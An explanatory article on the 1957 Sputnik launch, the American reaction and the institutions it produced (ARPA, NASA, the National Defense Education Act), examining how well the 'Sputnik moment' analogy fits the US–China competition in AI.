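# The space race and the "Sputnik moment" as an analogy for AI rivalry

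## What the comparison says, and the background it needs

The space race was a contest in rocketry and spaceflight between the United States and the Soviet Union. It began on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, and historians usually date its end to the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight of 1975. The launch alarmed much of Washington, and within a year the United States had a civilian space agency, a new military research agency and a federal law funding science education. The phrase "Sputnik moment" comes from this episode and means a rival's visible technical success that leads a country to believe it is falling behind and to mobilize. Since 2016, and especially since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, politicians, executives and journalists have applied the phrase to the competition between the United States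 and China in artificial intelligence.

The comparison usually has four steps: a rival springs a surprise, the nation takes alarm, the government mobilizes, and the nation wins. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, covered the first three, describing Sputnik as the shock that led to new government institutions and more federal money for research and science teaching. The Trump administration added the victory in its AI Action Plan of 2025. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, quotes the plan's line that America and its allies must win the AI race "just like we won the space race". Mathieson (2025), in *Will the US respond to AI rivals in the same way*, calls AI "an obvious Sputnik analogue". By his figures, the mobilization after Sputnik grew so large that about a tenth of all American research spending passed through NASA by 1969.

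Critics tend to attack one step and leave the rest alone. An essay from the think tank CSIS dismisses the "total surprise" of 1957 as a popular myth. The Intercept (2019) objects that the chief product of Cold War rocketry was a nuclear arsenal, and asks what "beating" China in AI would consist of. The journalists behind Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) see "no clear prize or finish line". All these critics could be right and the alarm of 1957 could still have done the United States a great deal of good, so it helps to take the story apart into claims that evidence can bear on separately:

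- *The surprise revealed a real lag.* The evidence here is what each country could have launched, and when, set against what it did launch.
- *The launch alarmed the public.* Opinion polls can settle this, provided nobody mistakes senators and newspaper editors for the public.
- *The alarm produced useful institutions.* A defender has to show that the institutions did good work, and also that the government would not have created them anyway.
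- *The race had a finish line.* Somebody must have drawn it. It matters whether they drew it before the running started or later, at a point they thought they could reach first.
- *Prestige was worth its price.* Foreign opinion would have to move, and then the change would have to get the winner something.
- *The rivalry led to agreement.* The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bars national claims in space and nuclear weapons in orbit, did come after ten years of rivalry. Whether the rivalry helped to bring it about is a further matter.

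Each claim has a counterpart in AI, and each can be true even if others are false. For example, a government can fund an excellent laboratory in response to a mistaken alarm, and a country can fall far behind without anyone noticing. A speaker who says "Sputnik moment" is usually asking the listener to accept several of these claims at once.

### Two satellites, both announced in advance

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a joint study of the Earth, its atmosphere and the Sun that ran for eighteen months from 1 July 1957. Scientists from 67 nations took part, working in 11 disciplines, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*. In Rome on 4 October 1954, three years to the day before Sputnik, the organizers approved an American-sponsored plan to orbit satellites during the IGY. The Soviet delegates stayed silent during the vote, according to the historian Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik,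 and The International Geophysical Year*. On 29 July 1955 President Eisenhower's press secretary announced that the United States would launch "small Earth-circling satellites" for the IGY. Four days later the Soviet academician Leonid Sedov told about fifty journalists in Copenhagen that a Soviet satellite should be possible within two years. Sputnik was launched two years and two months later.

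American officials wanted a satellite for military advantage and prestige as well as science. A satellite passes over other countries without their permission, and nobody knew in 1955 whether governments would accept this. NASA's *Korolev and Freedom of Space* recounts that a panel on surprise attack advised that year that a small scientific satellite should go up early, to establish "freedom of space" for the military satellites that would follow. The declassified file of the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957) includes NSC 5520, a draft policy on the satellite program from May 1955, more than two years before Sputnik. The draft predicted "considerable prestige and psychological benefits" for whichever nation launched first. It also warned that a Soviet first, with its obvious connection to long-range missiles, might weaken other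 countries' will to resist Communist threats.

The Americans then chose a rocket that was not part of the missile program. In August 1955 a Defense Department committee weighed three plans. The Air Force wanted to use its Atlas missile, but the committee feared that this would delay the missile's development and ruled it out. The Army proposed Project Orbiter, which would use an existing missile, the Redstone, to launch a five-pound satellite with poor instruments. The Naval Research Laboratory proposed Vanguard, which had good instruments but a rocket that had not yet been built. The committee chose Vanguard, and by some accounts the vote may have gone that way because one member was out sick. The program started with a budget of $20 million, and by April 1957 the cost had reached $110 million.

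Vanguard had a civilian style, but a Navy laboratory ran it and the Pentagon supplied the rocketry. Five days after Sputnik, Eisenhower (1957) explained in *Statement by the President Summarizing Facts* that his government had "deliberately separated" Vanguard from the missile effort to stress the science and keep the missiles on schedule. He granted that merging the two could already have put an American satellite in orbit. He also denied that the program had ever been a race with other nations. That denial is hard to reconcile with NSC 5520, or with his statement to the National Security Council in May 1957 that the launch itself would create the prestige, whatever instruments the satellite carried.

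### Why one rocket can carry a warhead or a satellite

The Soviet satellite program grew directly out of the missile program. On 20 May 1954 the government ordered the design bureau of Sergei Korolev, the leading Soviet rocket engineer, to build the R-7, the country's first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Six days later Korolev forwarded a colleague's report on an artificial satellite and pointed out that the new missile could launch one. Siddiqi records that the bureau called its planned satellite Object D because Objects A, B, V and G, the preceding letters of the Russian alphabet, were containers for nuclear warheads.

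In DW's *A shared history* (2017), the space historian David Baker explains how the same rocket can launch a warhead or a satellite. An ICBM climbs out of the atmosphere, reaches a peak speed of about 20,000 kilometers an hour and falls back to Earth thousands of kilometers away. A satellite in low orbit needs at least 28,000 kilometers an hour. At that speed, the Earth's surface curves away as fast as the satellite falls, so it never lands. Engineers get the extra speed from the same rocket by changing the guidance and lightening the load. In Baker's example, a rocket that can throw a two-ton warhead at the lower speed can put about one ton into orbit. The two loads have nearly the same kinetic energy, which is proportional to mass times the square of speed (2 × 20² = 800, 1 × 28² = 784). This is only a rough check, because a real rocket also has to accelerate its own empty stages.

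Converting the R-7 from a missile to a satellite launcher took modest changes. Korolev's engineers removed a 300-kilogram radio package, changed the engines' burn times, and replaced the warhead section with a new nose and a mechanism to release the satellite. A successful orbit therefore showed foreign governments that the Soviet Union had a rocket powerful enough to reach them with a bomb.

Launching a satellite did not demonstrate everything an ICBM needs. Baker lists two further problems: bringing the warhead back through the atmosphere at temperatures of up to about 5,000 degrees, and building a nuclear device that survives the trip and detonates at the right moment. The satellite itself threatened nobody. NSC 5520 had already noted that a bomb released from a satellite would not fall on the country below, because it would stay in orbit alongside the satellite.

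### What went up on 4 October

Object D was to be an orbiting laboratory of 1,000 to 1,400 kilograms. By late 1956 it was behind schedule, and the R-7's engines were performing below the design requirements. Korolev also mistook an American missile test that September for a secret, failed attempt to launch a satellite. In January 1957 he asked permission to launch a much simpler satellite first.

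The R-7 then failed three times between May and July before it flew 6,500 kilometers on 21 August. The Soviet news agency TASS announced the missile test six days later, and the few Americans who noticed mostly dismissed the claim. Korolev set the satellite launch for 6 October, then moved it up to 4 October because an American scientist was due to present a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" in Washington on the 6th. Korolev suspected that an American launch would accompany the paper. Soviet intelligence officers assured him that it would not, and no such launch took place.

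Sputnik 1 was a polished aluminum-alloy sphere 58 centimeters across. It weighed 83.6 kilograms, including 51 kilograms for the power supply. Korolev estimated that the planned Vanguard satellite weighed about 10 kilograms. Sputnik's two radio transmitters, at about 20 and 40 megahertz, sent short pulses that a receiver turned into a steady "beep-beep". The Soviet magazine *Radio* had printed the frequencies months before so that amateurs could tune in. Anyone with a suitable receiver could check the satellite as it passed over, whereas the claim of a missile test in August had rested on Moscow's word alone.

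### What a frontier AI model is

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A general model can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, such systems now converse fluently in many languages, write computer code, produce images and short videos, and solve graduate-level problems in mathematics and science.

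A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, a computer runs a passage of text through it, compares its prediction of the next word or part of a word with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then refine the trained model for particular uses, a stage called post-training, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* reports that improvements increasingly come from this stage.

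Training takes chips, data and people who know how to use both. RUSI's *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?* summarizes the scaling laws that companies have followed for some years, under which performance improves as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of data and the computing power. According to the International AI Safety Report, the largest training runs of 2025 probably used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A single chip doing a quadrillion operations a second would need about 3,000 years for that, so developers link tens of thousands of chips in one data center.

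The direct competitors are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. According to Stanford University's annual AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026), American companies produced 50 notable models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, double their total for the year before. These counts depend on which models the compilers consider notable. Several Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

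Both rivals depend on other countries for essential parts of the supply chain. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that the United States has more than ten times as many data centers as any other country, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Since 2022, American export controls have limited China's access to the most advanced of these chips. Researchers are also scarce. The United States has more of them than any other country, but Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

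### Three kinds of race

People who speak of an AI race, or of the space race, may mean different contests. *Introduction to Outer Space*, a 1958 pamphlet by Eisenhower's science advisers, already listed defense, national prestige and scientific observation as separate reasons for a space program, and said planners should weigh them together.

In a race for prestige, competitors want to be seen to come first, whatever the achievement is worth in itself, and second place earns little. Korolev understood this in 1955, when he wrote on a satellite study that success would have "enormous political significance" as evidence of the level of Soviet technology. A company or country that wants the top score on a public AI test for the headline is in the same kind of race.

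A race for a weapon is about power over the rival. Secrecy can be an advantage in such a race, and the side that comes second may still build enough to deter the side that came first. The race is also dangerous no matter who leads, and The Intercept accuses admirers of the space race of leaving that danger out of the story. In AI, this kind of race would cover models for cyberattack, intelligence work or the control of weapons. Sputnik counted in both kinds of race, because the satellite brought prestige and the rocket that launched it was an ICBM.

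Economic use differs again, because a general-purpose technology such as electricity brings most of its economic benefit as it spreads. A latecomer that adopts it widely can do better than the inventor, and both can end up richer. The Cipher Brief still takes the space race as a model, arguing that it set off innovation across many industries. Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* disagrees, arguing that the effects of the space race stayed largely within telecommunications and aerospace, whereas people expect AI to change every sector. A country could lose its lead in this contest without any single event to alarm it. RUSI describes how this could happen to the United States, with Chinese firms deploying cheap models across the economy while American policymakers realize only slowly that they backed the wrong approach.

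## How Washington and the public reacted to Sputnik in 1957

President Eisenhower had expected a Soviet satellite and said Sputnik did not worry him. Many senators and editors treated it as an emergency and assumed ordinary Americans felt the same. Surveys at the time suggest that most did not, at least in the first weeks.

### What the CIA had told the White House

The CIA had anticipated a Soviet satellite for three years. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, an assistant to its director, wrote that either the United States or the Soviet Union could almost certainly launch one within three years, and he suggested that the United States go first for prestige. In December 1955 the intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958. In a second estimate, in March 1957, they moved the date up to 1957 and predicted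 a major Soviet effort to be first. In May the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, briefed Eisenhower on activity at Tyuratam, a new Soviet rocket range. The evidence came from the U-2, a secret high-altitude spy plane, and some analysts thought the Soviets were preparing to launch a satellite there.

The CIA knew much less about the launch date. On 5 July Dulles wrote to Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, that the evidence was not enough to give even a probable date. A report later that month quoted a Soviet scientist as saying the launch would be "this September or October". Another report, on 30 September, included a Soviet claim that the satellite was still being tested. It was in orbit four days later. A CIA review in 1958 admitted that the agency had said the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957 but had never predicted that they would.

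Eloise Page, who collected scientific intelligence for the CIA, said in an interview years later that by May 1957 her unit had narrowed the launch to the two weeks ending on 4 October. She said the colonel who chaired the committee that could have circulated this estimate refused to do so because he believed nothing the Soviets said, and that he lost a bet with her over it for a case of champagne. The surviving reports do not support her May date, since the earliest one to name September or October is from July.

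Dulles told the National Security Council (1957) on 10 October that the launch "had not come as a surprise". Eisenhower had been vaguer in public the day before. When a reporter asked him in *The President's News Conference* (1957) whether he had known that a launch was imminent, he answered "Not imminent" and added that he was not sure anyone had ever told him officially that the Soviets were working on it, although Dulles had briefed the Council on that work in January.

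Journalists and most members of Congress had none of this information. Richard Russell, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, told a journalist that October that a few senior members did. Russell was alarmed despite knowing in advance. *One Small Ball in the Air*, from the spaceflight history site American Spacecraft, quotes him as saying that the Russians now had "the ultimate weapon".

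### Why Eisenhower was calm

On 8 October Eisenhower met his advisers, and Quarles said that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally" by establishing freedom of space. The president then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. Two days later Quarles told the Council that Sputnik had passed over practically every nation on Earth and that none had yet protested. The Soviet government would therefore find it awkward to object when an American satellite crossed Soviet territory. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) records that on 7 February 1958 two advisers brought Eisenhower a plan for a satellite that would photograph the ground, circle the Earth three times and eject its film in a capsule.

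The Christian Science Monitor's *What Eisenhower Did Not Reveal* concludes that Eisenhower welcomed Sputnik. He did see an advantage in it within four days. But on 8 October he also asked the outgoing defense secretary to have the Army prepare a Jupiter-C rocket for a satellite launch, which suggests that he was unhappy about being second.

Eisenhower's other reason was that U-2 photographs had persuaded him that the Soviet Union was not far ahead in developing ICBMs. He could not tell the public this without revealing that American aircraft were secretly crossing Soviet territory. In November Dulles advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites. Eisenhower refused, although the disclosure might have quieted his critics.

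His confidence somewhat exceeded the evidence. The U-2 had only partly covered the missile sites, and in August the CIA could not tell a congressional subcommittee whether the Soviet ICBM test had succeeded. Quarles conceded to the Council that Soviet rocketry was more advanced than the government had believed. After the launch, a panel of missile experts told Dulles that the United States was two to three years behind the Soviet Union in experience with ballistic missiles. Nobody in Washington yet knew that the Soviet Union would build few usable ICBMs.

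Eisenhower gave the press a reassuring conclusion on 9 October but could offer little to support it. Merriman Smith of United Press opened by asking what he was going to do about the satellite, and Eisenhower replied with a long history of the satellite budget. He said that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air", and that it did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". In the next sentence he acknowledged that it proved the Soviets had a very powerful rocket, "and that is important". He had raised surveillance from orbit with his own advisers the day before, but when another reporter asked about it, he called it "a long ways off".

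Others in the administration were more dismissive. Time's *The Race to Come*, published that month, quotes Charles Wilson, who had just retired as defense secretary, calling Sputnik "a nice technical trick". Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, Allen's brother, was more careful. In *Draft Statements on the Soviet Satellite* (1957), he wrote that the launch was important but "involves no basic discovery". His draft became the core of the official line, and critics took that line as a sign that the president was out of touch.

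In private the Council was less united. Eisenhower told the members that anyone facing Congress or the press should say that the government had a good plan and would stick to it. Arthur Larson, who ran the United States Information Agency, said he was not sure he believed what he was about to say, but asked whether the country should try to achieve some of the next breakthroughs first, such as a manned satellite or a trip to the Moon. Eisenhower answered that the country could not try to beat the Soviets in every field. Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, feared that a race would pull the whole scientific community off course. But even Eisenhower asked whether American prestige would suffer if the Vanguard satellite fell out of orbit sooner than Sputnik.

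### From Sputnik 2 to the leaked report

On 3 November the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 2, with a dog named Laika aboard. The payload weighed 508 kilograms, six times as much as Sputnik 1, so "one small ball" no longer described what the Soviets could launch.

Four days later a panel of outside experts gave the Council a secret report, known as the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. The Council had ordered the study on 4 April 1957, six months before Sputnik's launch, though people often mistake the report for a response to the satellite. The study's original purpose was to compare ways of protecting civilians from nuclear attack. An *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian says that more than ninety people worked on it. According to a press report in the CIA's files, the panel widened its task into a comparison of American and Soviet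 weapons.

The panel's report, *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), recommended improvements to the bomber force and a national program of fallout shelters. The panel worried most that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground. According to Council minutes from January 1958, put online by the advocacy group ICAAD, the panel thought Soviet missiles could make this danger critical in 1959 or 1960, before America had many ICBMs. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked whether that forecast was valid.

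According to the minutes of the National Security Council meeting on 7 November, Eisenhower took the report seriously but resisted its scale. He asked how much of the national product Americans would accept spending, and whether the panel wanted controls on the economy. John Foster Dulles said the United States could "write off" all its European allies if it built shelters they could not afford. Eisenhower said a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program. He also wondered aloud how long the morning's business would stay secret.

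The Gaither report stayed secret for about six weeks. In December, Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* published most of its recommendations. In January, Vice President Richard Nixon argued that officially releasing them would now do little harm, and that the timetable was the dangerous part. The public learned from the leak that experts with access to secret intelligence were frightened, but the photographs that reassured Eisenhower remained secret.

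The Vanguard rocket failed between the presentation and the leak. Eisenhower's written statement of 9 October had announced a test launch for December, with the first fully instrumented satellite to follow in March. The test carried only a small sphere, but reporters knew from the announcement when to expect it. On 6 December, in front of television cameras, the rocket rose about a meter, fell back and exploded. The educational site Nebraska Studies reprints a next-day newspaper report of the explosion.

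### How alarmed the public was

In October 1958 a government seminar on how Americans react to crises looked back at the polls. The summary, the International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), reports the findings of the social psychologist Donald Michael. Several surveys had asked what the launch meant:

| Pollster | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Washington and Chicago | 50% saw a blow to American prestige |
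| Opinion Research Corporation | Not specified | 13% thought America dangerously behind, 36% behind but able to catch up, 46% at least abreast |
| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* | Minnesota | 65% thought America could launch a satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one |

Six months before Sputnik's launch, half of Americans had never heard of a satellite. In a Baltimore survey, about 17% had a realistic idea of what one was, and the flood of newspaper articles after October barely changed this. Asked how the Russians had done it, 54% in Baltimore had no idea and 25% said the Russians had tried harder. A reporter who asked people about Sputnik in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, mostly got a grin and a joke, and Gallup found that only about half of its respondents were surprised.

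Michael concluded that if Sputnik caused any trauma, "it occurred in Washington and not among the general public". He thought that officials had judged the public mood by the amount of news coverage and by statements from people promoting a cause. The coverage varied considerably, from a three-row headline in the *New York Times* to a short article on the third page of the *Milwaukee Sentinel*.

Many later accounts describe a much more frightened country. The Eisenhower Library writes that Americans "reacted with a great deal of fear". American Heritage, a history magazine, cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed that the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. That is consistent with Michael's evidence, because 49% of the Opinion Research Corporation's sample also thought America was behind. But nearly three quarters of that 49% expected America to catch up, so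 people could believe that the Soviets led without being especially afraid of them. American Heritage also mentions an article in *Life* called "The Case for Being Panicky", a title that suggests many readers may not have been panicking yet.

Personal reactions to Sputnik varied. The writer Paul Dickson, in PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*, remembers watching the satellite from a college football field and feeling "electrified, delirious". A sixteen-year-old in St. Louis wrote to Eisenhower that the country had to act before it was too late, while a fraternity in Arizona offered him its dog, Cosmo, for the first American satellite. Letters are a poor guide to public opinion, however. Raymond Bauer, the seminar's other speaker, recalled that 90% of the mail to Congress during a tariff debate had favored protection, while polls showed majority support for the trade act that protectionists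 opposed.

Michael's case has two weaknesses. The summary leaves out the wording of the questions and the size of the samples, and a sample from Washington and Chicago does not represent the nation. Most of the findings also concern the first satellite, so they probably miss the effect of Sputnik 2, the Vanguard explosion and the Gaither leak. On 7 November Eisenhower told the Council he had just received information that fear "had pervaded the population", though the minutes do not record the source. By April 1958 his popularity was at the lowest point of his presidency, but a recession was under way by then and would have hurt his popularity even without the satellites. The polls are good evidence against mass panic in October but much weaker evidence about the winter.

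### Who used the alarm

Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, heard the news at his Texas ranch. An aide later recalled that Johnson began planning a public investigation that night. He chaired the Senate's Preparedness Subcommittee, which gave him a platform, and its hearings on the satellite and missile programs opened on 25 November. When Eisenhower promised that the American satellite would be the better instrument, Johnson suggested that it might have chrome trim and automatic windshield wipers. American Spacecraft describes Sputnik as an issue that mattered to the country and could also advance Johnson's career and party.

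Other Democrats reacted just as quickly. Senator Henry Jackson proclaimed "a week of shame and danger", and Senator Stuart Symington, who had long argued that the Soviets were ahead in missiles, wanted a special session of Congress and a missile czar. Time pointed out that the same Democratic Congress had recently cut some $2 billion from the defense budget despite Eisenhower's public pleas.

The armed services and their suppliers also had much to gain. Trevor Gardner, who had run the Air Force's ballistic missile program, complained that at least nine such programs were competing for the same engineers, engines and public attention. Senator Butler of Maryland claimed that the Navy could launch a satellite at once if it wanted to. The Army gained most directly. In November its rocket team received authority for two launch attempts, after years in which Vanguard had priority. One major defense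 contractor told Time that America trailed because it had not "gone all out". Requests for CIA briefings on Soviet science rose at once, and the agency's analysts found the attention stimulating.

The launch strengthened an older argument by scientists and educators for money and influence. Eisenhower met scientists on 15 October to discuss science education, and in November he made Killian, the president of MIT, his first special assistant for science and technology. His cabinet discussed science and mathematics teaching on 2 December. Michael complained that the news media kept confusing science with engineering. This confusion helped the educators, because a failure to build a rocket in time was treated as a failure of the schools. John Foster Dulles had made a similar connection the day after the launch. His draft otherwise played down the satellite, but it listed "the high priority which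 the Soviet Union gives to scientific training" as one reason for the Soviet success.

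## The institutions created in 1958: ARPA, NASA and the education act

Some of the people who gained from the alarm over Sputnik had drawn up their proposals years earlier, and Eisenhower was now ready to listen. In June 1956 James Killian told a Senate hearing on air power that the Soviet Union was training more scientists and engineers than the United States and turning ideas into weapons faster. He wanted the government to spend more on basic research, which looks for new principles without a particular product in mind. In 1954 a House subcommittee had recommended that the secretary of defense pay for such research directly, outside the budgets of the Army, Navy and Air Force.

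On 15 October 1957, Eisenhower met scientists who advised the Office of Defense Mobilization, a government planning body. They wanted a full-time science adviser in the White House, supported by a committee of eminent scientists. Eisenhower said he had often felt the need for such help, and sent them to the Pentagon that day to repeat their case. On 7 November, the day he heard the Gaither panel, he announced in a broadcast address that he had appointed Killian to the post. He also promised that each new missile program would, where practicable, have a single manager regardless of which service it came from. He set up the President's Science Advisory Committee within weeks. Killian was not a scientist, but scientists trusted him to speak for them, and he helped to shape both ARPA and NASA.

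### How the Pentagon got ARPA

Neil McElroy, a corporate executive with no experience in government, became secretary of defense five days after the launch of Sputnik. On the day of the launch, 4 October, he was touring the Army's rocket center at Huntsville, Alabama, where the engineer Wernher von Braun and several generals begged him to let the Army launch a satellite.

All three services wanted the space mission. Army officers called the Moon "the high ground" and thought the Army should take it. The Air Force also claimed the whole mission. The Navy considered space above the oceans an extension of the sea, but it had little chance of winning the whole mission, so it proposed a joint organization. Each service believed that whoever developed a weapon would probably get to operate it, so each had a reason to start its own version. The Army and the Air Force were already building nearly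 identical intermediate-range missiles, Jupiter and Thor.

McElroy decided not to give the new projects to any of them. The physicist Ernest Lawrence and Charles Thomas, the president of the chemical company Monsanto, had urged him to create a research agency that reported directly to the secretary. He may also have been thinking of a small research group he had set up at his old company, Procter & Gamble. Killian later confirmed that the idea had not come from the White House, though the White House encouraged it.

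On 20 November McElroy told Congress that the agency would manage satellites and missile defense, and later "the vast weapon systems of the future". The services returned his draft charter within two days with the words "manage" and "operate" crossed out. The Air Force secretary argued that McElroy had no legal power to let such an agency sign contracts or run laboratories. In December, while McElroy was in Europe, the Air Force set up its own space directorate, but he made it withdraw the directorate. Eisenhower had been angry about service rivalry for years. In his State of the Union message of 9 January 1958 he declined to judge whether the disputes did harm, but said that "America wants them stopped". The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee then delayed the plan for several weeks because McElroy had not asked Congress for the authority.

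The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) came into being on 7 February 1958. The military services had won some concessions. The agency would stay small, have no laboratories of its own and place most of its contracts through them. By June 1959 it had about seventy professional staff at headquarters.

ARPA did not end the duplication. In the rush after Sputnik the Pentagon approved both Thor and Jupiter for production instead of choosing one.

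### ARPA loses its first job

ARPA began with authority over all American civilian and military space programs and over advanced missile defense research. Its first full-year budget was about $520 million, though the services had already planned to spend part of this money. Roy Johnson, the first director, gave up a $160,000 job at General Electric for one that paid $18,000. DARPA's *History and Timeline* lists long-lived rocket programs among the agency's early work. Its satellite projects included Transit, a forerunner of GPS, and TIROS, the first weather satellite, according to *DARPA*, a volume on the agency's first sixty years. ARPA also worked on reconnaissance satellites and on plans to put a man in space.

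ARPA lost most of its original work within two years. The civilian projects went to NASA and most of the military ones went back to the services. Congress also created a director of defense research and engineering, who took over much of ARPA's role as referee between the services. ARPA's director, Roy Johnson, had irritated Eisenhower by arguing loudly for a large military space program, and he left disillusioned in late 1959. ARPA's budget fell to $186 million.

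ARPA kept missile defense, nuclear test detection, rocket propellants and materials science. Johnson had paid little attention to the last three. His successors used them to build an agency that supported risky, long-term research, and they added computing in the early 1960s. ARPA's later reputation therefore rests mainly on work it took up after losing the job McElroy had created it to do.

### Why the space agency was civilian

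In early 1958, it was unclear whether the United States would have a civilian space agency. Michael Neufeld, a Smithsonian curator quoted in *DARPA*, says that "everything was up for grabs" and that the Air Force could well have dominated the program. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was promoting nuclear-powered rockets, also lobbied for the program, and its allies in Congress introduced bills to give it a space division.

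The winning candidate was the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian research body that had been working on rocket planes since 1946. On 14 January its director, Hugh Dryden, proposed that a civilian agency take charge of scientific research in space. He cited prestige and military necessity, and pointed out that NACA could expand quickly. Killian made much the same case to Eisenhower on 5 March, recommending a "strengthened and redesignated" NACA that could begin "with a minimum of delay". The plan let Eisenhower keep the scientific program separate from the missile program, as he had tried to do with Vanguard, without building an organization from scratch.

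Eisenhower sent Congress a bill in April, Congress passed a reworded version on 16 July, and he signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on 29 July. The act put NASA in charge of American activities in space except those connected with weapons, military operations or national defense, which stayed with the Pentagon. NASA and the Pentagon still went on using much the same rockets.

NASA opened on 1 October 1958 with NACA's 8,000 employees, three main laboratories and annual budget of about $100 million. It soon took in the Vanguard team and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and later von Braun's group from the Army. In its first years, NASA was therefore made up largely of people the government was already paying.

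### The National Defense Education Act

Proposals for federal aid to education had a longer history of failure. A presidential commission had called in 1947 for many more Americans to go to college. The House rejected bills to help the states build schools in 1956 and again in July 1957. The country was also short of mathematicians, for reasons unrelated to satellites. Computers had created a demand for them, and industry was hiring the people whom schools and universities needed to train the next generation.

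After Sputnik, supporters could present the aid as a matter of defense, and the name of the new law left no doubt about it. The final version of the National Defense Education Act passed the House by 212 votes to 85 and the Senate by 66 to 15, and Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1958. It covered much more than science:

- *Student loans.* Needy students could borrow at low interest. Colleges were to favor those who were strong in mathematics, engineering or a modern language, or who planned to teach. Borrowers who went on to teach in public schools could have part of the debt forgiven.
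- *Graduate fellowships.* These supported doctoral students, with priority for those who wanted to become professors.
- *School equipment.* Public schools received matching grants to equip classrooms for science, mathematics and modern languages.
- *Languages.* Universities received money to teach foreign languages and to study the regions where people spoke them.
- *Testing and guidance.* States could pay for counselors and for tests to identify gifted pupils.

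Early drafts of the education act included scholarships, but some members of Congress disliked giving students a "free ride", and only loans remained. The act's eight spending programs received $183 million in 1959, about a third of ARPA's opening budget, and $222 million in 1960.

Congress also required everyone who took money under the education act to swear that they did not believe in overthrowing the government. Barnard, Yale and Princeton refused to join the loan program on those terms, and 153 institutions had objected by the time Congress repealed the requirement in 1962.

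### What Sputnik caused and what it hastened

An Army rocket launched Explorer 1, the first American satellite, on 31 January 1958, a week before ARPA was founded and eight months before NASA opened. Eisenhower's order to prepare that rocket was enough to respond to Sputnik itself, but the new institutions were created in response to a wider fear that the Soviet Union would keep producing surprises.

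Some of these institutions owed more to Sputnik than others. Eisenhower already had science advisers, and Sputnik brought them into the White House. Something like ARPA was likely sooner or later. Besides the House subcommittee of 1954, the United States Chamber of Commerce had recommended in May 1957 that the secretary of defense control all military research, and Eisenhower reportedly agreed. But the services opposed McElroy so strongly that he might well have lost without the alarm over Sputnik.

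The case that Sputnik had a direct effect is stronger for NASA. In the summer of 1957 the government was treating its satellite as a temporary contribution to an international science project, and NACA did research without running large programs. Of the three, the education act probably owed most to the launch, since the House had rejected federal school aid less than three months earlier. But the launch probably affected votes more than the need for aid, because teachers were already in short supply and college enrollment was already growing.

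The budgets grew over several years, and not all at the same time:

| Budget | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| NACA, then NASA | About $100 million a year (1958) | $744 million (1961), $5.9 billion (1966) |
| National Science Foundation | $40 million (1958) | $134 million (1959) |
| Research by the Defense Department, Atomic Energy Commission and NASA together | Under $5 billion (1959) | Over $13 billion (1964) |

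Extending the earlier trend gives a rough measure of the combined effect. If research spending by the three agencies in the last row had continued to grow in a straight line from 1955–1959, it would have reached about $6 billion in 1964. The actual figure was more than twice that. Sputnik does not account for the whole difference, because much of the extra money went to NASA after May 1961, when a different president committed the country to a Moon landing following new Soviet successes.

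The boom was also short. Spending by the three agencies stayed around $13–14 billion for the rest of the 1960s, as the Vietnam War strained the budget and NASA failed to find a large mission to follow Apollo. Public and private spending on research and development fell from 3% of the national product in the mid-1960s to 2.3% in 1973.

### What the spending achieved

Measuring the economic return is difficult because NASA looked for contractors that were already good at the relevant technology, and those firms might have grown anyway. *Moonshot*, a working paper by the economists Kantor and Whalley (2023), gets around this by using the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology as a list of what a country needed to get into space. It searches American patents from before 1958 for the same technologies, to find which industries in which counties were already working on them. It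 uses the Soviet list because a list of NASA's own purchases would have brought back the original problem.

Kantor and Whalley then compared those local industries with others, before and after the race began, using census figures on manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. The two groups had followed similar trends before Sputnik. Kantor and Whalley also checked that military contracts did not explain the results.

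The favored industries grew a great deal. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor puts the effect at 35 to 50% in employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials and services it buys). But other industries in the same county did not benefit, and neither did neighboring counties. The favored firms grew without becoming much more productive. The effects were not much larger in the late 1980s than in the 1960s, although they should have grown if other firms were slowly learning to use the new technology.

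Kantor and Whalley also estimated a fiscal multiplier, the extra output from each extra dollar of government spending. In the working paper it was about 1.6, close to estimates for ordinary government spending. By the time of the interview it was about 0.3, or thirty cents of output per dollar of NASA spending. Such a large revision makes the exact figure hard to rely on. The lack of wider spillovers is a firmer finding because it appears in both versions. The published article, *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), calls the economic effects "only modest".

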